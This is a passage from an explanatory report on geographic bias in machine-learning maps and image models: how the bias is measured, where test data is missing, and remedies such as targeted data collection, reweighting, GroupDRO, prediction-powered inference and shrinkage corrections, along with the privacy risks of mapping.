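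Wongso and colleagues also noticed that SSI depends on accuracy, but they report the opposite direction, with a high SSI for a model that is wrong almost everywhere. The direction may depend on how the program codes the answers. In the algorithm printed in *GeoBS*, wrong answers and the empty background both have the value 0, so a model that is always wrong produces no pattern.

Their solution is to shuffle the model's right and wrong answers among the test points, recalculate the score and subtract the new score from the original. This removes the part of the score that chance would produce, so the corrected score averages zero if errors fall at random, whatever the model's accuracy. On everyday photographs, mostly from the United States, the open-weight decision models were more accurate than models trained for the task, but their errors were more clustered according to the corrected scores.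 Equal gaps can still produce different corrected scores, so comparisons between models of very different accuracy remain rough.

A more serious problem is that *GeoBS* leaves out circles in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because their scores could become infinite. Suppose a model is always right in 20 countries and always wrong in another. The program drops every circle that lies within one country and scores only those that cross the border of the failing country. If no test points lie near that border, no circles remain to be scored, even though the geographic bias is as extreme as possible.

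The scores can also disagree with one another. This is what happened on iNat2018 when the classifier received locations through an encoder called Space2Vec.

| Measure | Images only | With location |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 73.5% |
| Marked SSI | 171 | 255 |
| Grid score | 2.12 | 1.67 |
| Ring score | 1.95 | 1.47 |
| Sector score | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| Xie and colleagues' measure | 21.8 | 18.9 |

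Adding location made the model more biased according to Marked SSI and less biased according to the other four measures. *TorchSpatial*, which had only the SSI scores, concluded that nearly all location encoders increase geographic bias. At least on this dataset, that conclusion depends on the choice of score. Part of the rise in Marked SSI may also come from the higher accuracy.

An audit that reports only one of these scores is therefore hard to interpret. Accuracy by region, reported with the number of test points in each region, is a cruder measure, but it shows where the model performs badly and by how much. The spatial scores are more useful as a follow-up, to look for clusters of errors that cross the boundaries of the chosen regions.

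### Places with no test data

Auditors cannot measure a model's error in places where nobody has collected correct answers. Places that lack training data usually lack test data too, because both tend to come from the same surveys and maps. The GeoBS experiments used circles large enough to contain at least 100 test points each, and in a country with few test points such a circle may extend over several neighbouring countries. An audit may therefore entirely miss the places that the model serves worst.

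An auditor can imitate a region without labels by hiding the labels from a region that has them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (2026) tested forest models this way in Africa, South Asia and South America. For each region, it compared a model trained only on that region, a model trained everywhere else and a model trained on everything. The performance of the model trained everywhere else indicates what to expect without local labels. But regions that have labels may differ from those that never had any, for instance because they are more peaceful or easier to reach.

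Another way is to check whether the unlabelled places resemble the labelled ones, which requires only the model's inputs. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) studies a technique that trains a second model to tell the two sets of places apart. If the second model does no better than guessing, the sets are similar and the test results probably carry over to the unlabelled places, but if it separates them easily, the results may not carry over.

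Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend a similar check for each place on the map. It identifies the area of applicability, where the inputs are no more unusual than those in the tests. In their Amazon simulations, the estimated error was closer to the true error when they considered only this area. A map-maker can leave the rest blank, which at least shows where knowledge is missing. However, the check cannot detect places where familiar inputs have a different meaning, as in the earlier example of metal roofs.

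Measuring geographic bias reliably requires new reference data. Linnenbrink and colleagues and *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) both state that an unbiased estimate of a map's accuracy requires a probability sample, in which every place on the map has a known chance of selection. Such samples are rare because remote places are expensive to visit, but they can be much smaller than a training set. Like the survey that follows a US census, the sample should be collected separately from the original data so that it doesn't miss the same places. If a model is 80 per cent accurate in one region and 70 per cent in another, about 290 randomly chosen test points in each would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

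## Correcting geographic bias

A developer can address a geographic bias by changing the data, the training or the finished map. Collecting data in neglected places usually costs the most, but it adds information about them. Most later remedies are cheaper because they make better use of existing data, so they can do little for a place with hardly any data.

### Collecting more data

Humanitarian campaigns have already given many of the least developed cities better coverage in OpenStreetMap than middle-income ones have. HeiGIT's *New Publication in “Nature Communications” on the Unequal Distribution of Building Data*, a summary of Herfort and colleagues' study, reports that coverage in Sévaré, Mali, rose in large jumps, which indicate mapping events. Santiago de Chile, in a much richer country, had only just over a quarter of its buildings on the map in January 2023. Campaigns follow disasters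 and aid, so a city with neither may wait a long time to be mapped. Herfort hopes to learn from the cities outside Europe where local volunteers have built detailed maps, and to help similar cities do the same.

Volunteers' building outlines are probably more useful for training a building detector when they completely cover a village than when the same number are scattered over a city, because each unmapped building beside a mapped one trains the detector to ignore buildings.

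Developers of image models can pay people to photograph what the web lacks. *GeoDE* (2023), which introduced the test set of everyday objects from six regions, puts the cost at $1.08 per picture, not counting researchers' time. At that price, its 62,000 pictures cost about $67,000. The paper also compared a model trained on 38,353 ImageNet pictures with one trained on the same number of pictures, including 29,820 from GeoDE split equally among the six regions.

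| Test region | ImageNet only | With GeoDE pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% |
| Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% |
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% |

The gap between the best and worst regions halved, from 7.2 to 3.6 percentage points. Part of the improvement must come from the training and test pictures being similar, since crowdworkers took both for the same project. On Dollar Street, a set of pictures by other photographers, overall accuracy on 13 kinds of object rose less, from 60 to 69 per cent, and accuracy on dustbins, stoves and medicine fell.

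A further experiment separated the two effects. It added one region's pictures at a time, removed the same number of ImageNet pictures, and tested the model on that region and on Europe. Accuracy rose in both, but by more in the region that supplied the pictures. Europe's gain reflects the way the pictures were taken, which was the same in every region. The extra gain in the supplying region is good evidence for the third prediction, that data from thinly covered places reduces the error there. Accuracy was still rising when the pictures ran out.

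A small number of pictures from the setting where a model will be used can be as useful for training as many pictures from elsewhere. One model needed 3,000 pictures from GeoDE to recognise objects in Dollar Street as well as a model trained on 250 pictures from Dollar Street itself.

Sometimes the missing data doesn't exist. Street-level photographs, for example, are scarce in the countryside because camera cars seldom go there. *GAIR* (2025) presents a model that learns from street photographs, satellite images and coordinates. It filled the rural gap with 200,000 more samples that didn't need street photographs. The model's Marked SSI, one of the spatial bias scores described earlier, fell considerably. That score also changes with accuracy, so the drop doesn't show how much rural predictions improved.

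### Choosing where to collect next

Togo's agriculture ministry surveys about 2,000 households a year and wants to use the results to train a model that maps farming from satellite images. It has a small budget for extra households. Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping on a Budget*, studied where to spend such a budget when remote regions cost more to reach. Their method chooses the sample with the highest value of

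U = −λ Σ_g γ_g / √n_g − (1 − λ) / √n

Here γ_g is group g's share of the population, n_g is its number of labels, n is the total number of labels and λ sets the balance between representation and size. The formula follows Rolf and colleagues' model of error, in which each extra label from a group helps less than the one before. Adding 12 labels to a group that has 4 cuts its 1/√n_g from 0.5 to 0.25, while adding the same 12 to a group that has 400 hardly changes that group's value. The groups can be administrative regions or sets of places that look alike from above. The formula can be used without knowing any labels in advance, so it suits a survey that has to be planned all at once.

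Betti and colleagues tested the method by hiding labels they already had. They started from a clustered survey of a few regions and compared several ways of extending it. The table shows R² for the whole country, with budgets in arbitrary units.

| Task and extra budget | Before | More from the same regions | As many labels as possible | Random clusters | Balanced by region | Balanced by image type |
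|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil, Togo (500) | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Consumption, India (2,000) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Population density, US (500) | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Tree cover, US (500) | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Buying as many labels as possible means buying the cheapest ones, which come from regions the survey already covers. In Togo, adding these labels did not improve the model. Spreading the labels out geographically worked much better in Togo and India, but made little difference in the United States.

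The advantage of careful balancing over random clusters is less certain, because the differences are often within the variation between repeated runs. With half the budget in India, random clusters scored 0.26 and the balanced samples scored 0.19 and 0.18. A ministry without a statistician could therefore get much of the benefit by surveying its extra households in random clusters across the country.

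Better sampling has limits. Even with twice the budget, the best R² for soil in Togo was 0.23, perhaps because satellite images show little about soil chemistry. The method is also designed to maximize average accuracy across the country, so its predictions may be inaccurate in a small region, although Betti and colleagues note that users could prioritize accuracy in chosen areas instead.

### Weighting the data that exist

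If nobody can collect more data, an analyst can give more weight to records from groups that the data under-represent. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. The weight for group g is

w_g = (g's share of the population) / (g's share of the sample)

and the corrected average is the sum of each record's value times its weight, divided by the number of records. The population shares usually come from a census, so the weights inherit its errors.

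Suppose 40 per cent of a country's people are rural, and the census misses 10 per cent of them but no one in the towns. It then counts 36 rural people for every 60 urban ones, a rural share of 37.5 per cent. A sample of phone users is only 20 per cent rural. If half of rural people and a tenth of urban people are poor, the true national poverty rate is 26 per cent. The unweighted phone sample gives an estimate of 18 per cent, and weighting it to the census's rural share raises the estimate to 25 per cent.

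| Source of the rural share | Rural share | Estimated poverty |
|---|---|---|
| True population | 40% | 26% |
| Sample without weights | 20% | 18% |
| Sample weighted to the census | 37.5% | 25% |

The error in the poverty estimate equals the error in the rural share multiplied by the difference in poverty rates between rural and urban groups. Even with an imperfect census, weighting cuts the error in the rural share from 20 percentage points to 2.5, which reduces the error in the poverty estimate from eight points to one.

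That would not be true if the census were the more skewed of the two. Thomson and colleagues found average census undercounts of 46 per cent in slums and 6 per cent elsewhere. In a city where 20 per cent of people live in slums, a census with those undercounts would put the slum share at 12.6 per cent. A survey whose respondents are 15 per cent slum residents would be closer to the truth, and weighting it to the census would make it worse. An analyst should compare the likely errors of both sources before weighting. *B-Fair* similarly warns that audits can give false confidence where population estimates are very uncertain and the method ignores that uncertainty.

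Weighting also works only if the people in the sample resemble the people they represent. If the poorest villagers have no phones, counting villagers with phones twice still leaves the poorest out of the data. When a region has no records, its sample share is zero, so its weight is undefined.

A group with only a few records can be reweighted, but the weight may be too large to be useful. Suppose a sample of 1,000 records includes only 10 rural ones, while the population is 40 per cent rural. Each rural record gets a weight of 40 and each urban one about 0.6. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 61, so the weighted average is roughly as precise as one from 61 evenly drawn records.

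### A test on social media data

*Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) tested whether weighting users to match census figures improves a model's predictions. The researchers used tweets from 6.06 million users in 2,041 US counties to predict heart disease deaths, suicides, life satisfaction and self-reported health. They estimated each user's age, gender, income and education from their language, weighted the users to match their county's census figures, and trained a regression on the weighted word use.

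Without weights, the average correlation between predicted and true county values was 0.640. Weighting by education raised it to 0.648, but weighting by income lowered it to 0.599 and by age to 0.487. Weighting by all four characteristics lowered it to 0.627 or 0.541, depending on how the researchers combined them.

Giorgi and colleagues traced the losses to two problems. The estimated ages and incomes were shrunk towards the average of the training data, so the model put too many users in some groups and too few in others. Many groups were also nearly empty, since a county could have as few as 100 users spread over 11 age bands, and the few users in a sparse band got very large weights.

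They therefore stretched the estimates to match national figures for Twitter users, and merged neighbouring bands until each had a minimum number of people. With a minimum of 50, weighting by income gave a correlation of 0.674, clearly better than no weighting. Weighting by age still did slightly worse than no weighting.

The test shows that a correction that is standard for averages can make a predictive model less accurate. A regression may not need the correction if the skew is similar in every county, because it can learn how Twitter users' language relates to the health of the whole county. The test doesn't show whether the weights helped the worst-covered places, because it concerned demographic groups within counties and scored accuracy across all counties.

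### Why weights can fade in a neural network

Developers can also apply weights during training, so that a mistake on a rural image counts for more than one on an urban image. In a simple model, this trades some accuracy on urban images for accuracy on rural ones. A large network may be able to fit every training example, which leaves no trade-off for the weights to change.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with importance weights that favoured one animal by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training but no clear effect after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different importance weights agreed with each other about as much as networks that differed only in their random starting values.

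The usual training objective helps to explain this. If z measures how confidently the network gives the right answer, the penalty for a well-fitted example is roughly e^(−z). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing z by 5.5. As training continues, z keeps growing and this fixed amount matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a mathematical account of the effect.

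Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, restored some of the weights' influence, though it is hard to tell how large a penalty a given weight needs. Stopping training early would also preserve some of that influence. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposed a loss that falls more slowly, like 1/z^α. A weight then has the same effect as dividing z by a fixed factor, and this effect doesn't fade as z grows.

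### Training for the worst-served places

Instead of setting weights in advance, a developer can adjust them during training according to how well the model does in each place. In group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), training tries to minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average error:

minimise over models: max_g (average loss in group g)

The algorithm raises the weight of any group with a high loss. It needs fixed groups, and a model that is fair with one set of boundaries may not be fair with another.

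Xie and colleagues dealt with this by changing the boundaries during training. After their crop-mapping network has trained normally, a "referee" program picks one of 24 grids at random, scores the network in each cell, and compares each score with the normally trained network's average on that grid. The cells furthest below that average get the highest learning rate in the next round, so their examples change the network most. Cells at or above the average get a learning rate of zero. The program then picks another grid, so that no single set of boundaries dominates.

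Overall accuracy barely changed. By one version of the F1 score, the network went from 0.572 to 0.573, while the average distance between a cell's score and the expected one fell by 21 per cent. By another version, which counts all crops equally, F1 went from 0.377 to 0.374 and the distance fell by 39 per cent. However, Xie and colleagues chose training and test locations at random within the same part of California, so many test points had training points nearby. The result shows that a network's accuracy can be made more even across places with data, which is easier than improving accuracy in places without any.

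A model can become fairer or more biased across locations while its overall accuracy stays the same. *Sailing in the location based fairness bias sphere* (2022) showed this by steering training in either direction on crops in the United States and oil palm plantations in Indonesia.

### A 2026 comparison

*FairRSFM* (Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026) compared three remedies on three satellite foundation models and four datasets. It grouped places by biome, such as forest, grassland or desert, kept the pretrained models fixed, and trained only the final part that gives the answer.

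Three remedies are GroupDRO, reweighting and projection. Reweighting starts with higher weights for rarer biomes and updates them after each pass through the data. If the average score over biomes is 0.8 and one biome scores 0.6, its weight is multiplied by 1 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 1.125, before rescaling. Projection works on the lists of numbers that the pretrained model produces for each image. It removes the directions in which the averages for different biomes differ, so that the final part of the model receives less of the information that distinguishes a desert image from a forest one.

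The table gives the worst biome's score, out of 100, for the model SatMAE. The scores are F1 for the first two datasets and intersection over union for the others.

| Dataset | Test images in the worst biome | Ordinary training | Reweighting | GroupDRO | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European land cover (EuroSAT) | 25 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 76.6 |
| European land cover (BigEarthNet) | 336 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
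| South African crops | 124 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Global land cover | 113 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 31.7 | 30.3 |

GroupDRO's 15-point gain on EuroSAT is by far the largest in the table, but it was measured on 25 test images, so a few images could account for it. Where the worst biome has more than 100 images, no remedy gains as much as two points.

Hossain and colleagues concluded that no method was consistently best. Reweighting was the most dependable, since it raised the worst biome's score in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gain was two points or less in ten of them, and both larger gains were on EuroSAT. This result can be reconciled with Byrd and Lipton's, because the small part of the model that was trained here probably could not fit every example, so the weights could still affect which examples it fit best.

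The effect on overall performance varied widely. With the model DOFA on BigEarthNet, GroupDRO raised the worst score by less than one point and lowered the overall score by almost five, from 47.7 to 43.0. With a third model, Prithvi-EO-2.0, projection improved both scores on the same dataset, the worst from 46.1 to 50.3 and the overall from 60.1 to 62.8. But it lowered both scores on global land cover, perhaps because the numbers that encode the biome also help to identify the land cover. Since developers can't predict the outcome, it is worth trying several remedies and comparing them on data kept out of training.

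These groups are also only a rough guide to geographic bias. A rich province and a poor one can share a biome, so a method that balances deserts against forests would not correct for the difference between them.

### Adapting a model with local labels

A developer can use a few labels from a new region to adjust a model trained elsewhere. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, fifty local fields per crop recovered most of the accuracy lost between the United States and India. The number of labels a region needs depends on what is wrong with the imported model.

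A constant error is the easiest to correct. Suppose a wealth model trained on data from abroad scores villages 5 points too high on average, and its errors for individual villages vary around that average with a standard deviation of 8. A surveyor can measure the average error in m randomly chosen villages and subtract it from the model's estimates. This correction will typically be off by 8/√m points. With two villages that is 5.7 points, more than the original 5-point bias, so the correction could make the estimates worse. With 16 villages it is 2 points, and with 64 it is 1.

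Shifting all predictions by a constant might suit Tempov, Zheng and colleagues' wealth model, which still ranked places well in countries left out of training but estimated their level of wealth less reliably. A constant shift can't change the order of predictions, so a model that has learned the wrong relationship, such as between metal roofs and wealth, needs more labels.

Fine-tuning a model on local samples can create a new bias within the region, since surveyors tend to visit places that are easy to reach. In *Referee-Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Locational Fairness*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training a second model on many regions to guide the main model's fine-tuning fairly in a new one. They report that in tests on crops and transport safety, this made performance more even across places and left overall quality about the same. The method still needs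 local labels from the neglected parts of the region.

### Correcting totals and averages

Sometimes the user of a map wants an average for a province or a country instead of a prediction for each village. A small random sample of true values can then correct the map without any retraining. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and for an average its formula is

estimate = (average prediction everywhere else) − (average of prediction minus truth in the sample)

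If a map gives a province an average wealth of 35 but overestimates 100 randomly chosen villages by 4 points on average, the corrected figure is 31. Surveyors could instead ignore the map and average the 100 true values, but that estimate would usually be less precise. When the map covers many more places than the sample, the uncertainty of the corrected figure depends on the map's errors, while that of the survey average depends on differences in wealth between villages. Using the map therefore gives roughly the same precision as surveying 1/(1 − R²) times as many villages without it. That is four times as many for an R² of 0.75, but only 1.4 times as many for an R² of 0.30. Because the method helps less where the map is less accurate, a thinly covered province may need more survey villages than a well-covered one to reach the same precision.

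*Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* applied the method to relationships between variables. One test estimated how forest cover in the United States changes with elevation, using 67,968 points from a map and 500 true values. The estimate from the map alone was too weak, and its margin of error excluded the correct value. The combined estimate's margin of error included the correct value and was narrower than the margin from the 500 true values alone. Across the study's applications, adding map data made estimates as precise as those from a sample of true values up to 17 times the size.

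The method works only if the sample is random. If surveyors reach only villages near roads, it subtracts the error for those villages, which may differ from the error elsewhere. A single national correction can also hide geographic bias. If a map is right in one half of a country and 8 points too high in the other, subtracting the average error of 4 corrects the national figure but leaves the first half 4 points too low and the second 4 points too high. A planner comparing the two halves needs a random sample from each. The paper recommends that map-makers publish such a sample with every map, which would spare each user from collecting one.

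### Undoing shrinkage in poverty maps

In their 2025 work on poverty maps, Pettersson and colleagues tested corrections for shrinkage towards the average that need no new survey data. The simplest uses labelled places that the developers kept out of training. A straight line fitted to predictions against true values has some slope k and intercept m, and the correction reverses it:

corrected score = (prediction − m) / k

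With an average slope of 0.79, the linear correction changes the estimate for a group of villages from 15.8 points below average to 20 points below. In simulations of aid projects with known effects, uncorrected predictions recovered about 54 per cent of each effect, while linearly corrected predictions recovered almost exactly the full effect.

The correction works for averages over many places. For a single village, it also divides the random error by 0.79, which makes the error about 27 per cent larger. It does not change the ranking of villages.

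Pettersson and colleagues also tested Tweedie's correction, which adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are. On African survey data, it reduced the average error for districts from 2.67 to 2.39 points and raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90. When they compared the wealth of places with and without aid projects, it cut the typical error from 0.69 to 0.57. Prediction-powered inference with a tenth of the true values had a typical error of 0.73, but it became more accurate than Tweedie's correction as more true values became available.

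It is unclear why Tweedie's correction works so well here. With the setting used in these tests, the printed formula should leave a group's average unchanged if the frequencies come from that same group. The gains therefore presumably depend on how the researchers applied it.

An alternative is to change the training objective so that it penalises errors in whichever fifth of the wealth range has the largest bias. This raised the slope to 0.99 but lowered R² from 0.74–0.76 to 0.67–0.70, so the map became less biased at the extremes but less accurate overall.

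None of these corrections accounts for shrinkage that differs between countries. If the slope were 0.79 across Africa but 0.6 in a country with few surveys, villages 20 points below average would be predicted to be 12 points below, and the continental correction would move them only to 15 points below. Pettersson and colleagues warn against treating the corrected predictions as fully unbiased.

Other output corrections target fairness between places. *B-Fair* describes a 2025 method that adjusts a finished model's results to reduce unfairness while limiting the loss of performance. Its measure of unfairness is designed to be hard to manipulate by redrawing boundaries. Like any such method, it can only adjust for unfairness that is detectable in the available data.

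### Marking where a model does not apply

When no correction is possible, a map-maker can still mark the area of applicability, the part of the map where the test results should hold. Meyer and Pebesma (2020) introduced this method in *Predicting into unknown space?*, citing a global map of soil nematodes that gave predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia without training data from either.

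The calculation puts the model's inputs, such as rainfall and temperature, on a common scale and multiplies each by its importance to the model. It then measures how far a new place is from the most similar training place, in terms of these inputs and not in kilometres:

dissimilarity = (distance to the nearest training place) / (average distance between training places)

In their example, the nearest training place is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29, so the dissimilarity is 2.46 divided by 2.29, or 1.07. To set a limit, the method splits the training data into parts, as it does for testing, and calculates the dissimilarity of each training place by comparing it only with places in the other parts. It accepts a new place if its dissimilarity is no higher than the 95th percentile of these values.

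Meyer and Pebesma checked this in 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. Inside the area of applicability, the average difference between the expected and actual error was 0.002, on a variable that ranged from 0 to 1 in their example. Errors outside the area were considerably larger than expected. The usual measure of a random forest's uncertainty, how much its trees' predictions vary, may not reveal these larger errors, because all the trees can predict the same wrong value from the edge of the training data.

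A new place falls inside the limit if it is similar enough to just one training place, even if that training place was unusual or mislabeled. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* adds a count of how many training places are similar enough, which separates well-supported predictions from those that depend on one record.

Leaving these places blank avoids false precision but does not help the people who live there. An aid agency that ranks districts by predicted poverty might skip the blank ones, and their residents could miss out on aid because their district lacks data. The blank areas are more useful for deciding where to survey next.

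### The risks of being mapped

Filling a gap in the data can also harm the people who were missing from it. A detailed map of an informal settlement could help a government find homes that it wants to demolish. Location data about a displaced or persecuted group could help someone track its members. People who avoid census-takers may be right to do so, and correcting their absence as if it were a technical fault could expose them without their consent.

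One reply is that being missing from the map is also dangerous, since a hamlet that is not in the data may get no vaccines and no evacuation. Staying out of OpenStreetMap also gives less protection than it once did, because companies and governments can detect buildings from satellite images without anyone's help. But this reply is stronger for buildings than for personal data, because satellite images show little about who lives in a house, which a census or a phone record can reveal.

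Developers can reduce the risk by publishing less detail than they collect. In the household surveys used for many poverty maps, the published location of each village is shifted, and Meta deletes small counts from its phone data. Both measures protect privacy but make the data less accurate in sparsely populated places, where accuracy is already low. Consent is another safeguard. *GeoDE* paid the people who took its pictures, obtained the rights and kept out personal information, none of which is usual for pictures collected from the web. Residents who help to make a map can also say what should stay off it, though a vote in favour of mapping may not protect a minority that would rather not appear.

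### When equal error is the wrong aim

Many of these methods treat equal accuracy as the goal, and a model can reach it by being equally bad everywhere. Among the crop-mapping models Xie and colleagues tested, the one trained with fairness enforced from the start was the fairest by one measure but also the least accurate. Maximizing the score in the worst region avoids this problem, because lowering accuracy elsewhere doesn't raise that score.

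The same error can also do more harm in one place than in another. A 10 per cent error in a population map may hardly matter in a suburb with several hospitals, but could leave a remote district without enough vaccine. A planner who wants to minimise total harm should therefore aim for greater accuracy where errors do more harm.

Suppose the error in each of two districts is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels there, and the same error does eight times as much harm in district A as in district B. Total harm is then proportional to 8/√n_A + 1/√n_B. For a fixed total number of labels, harm is lowest when A gets 8^(2/3) = 4 times as many as B. With 500 labels, A gets 400 and B gets 100, and the error in A is half the error in B. Splitting the labels equally would make the errors equal but raise total harm by about 14 per cent.

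Deciding how much harm each error does is difficult. The people who set the figure at eight probably know well-covered places best, so they may underestimate the needs of other places. Equal error is a sensible starting point when nobody has a defensible estimate of the harm. A planner could also set a maximum error for every district and spend the rest of the budget where errors do the most harm. Either way, some labels have to come from the neglected districts, or nobody can check whether the limit is met.
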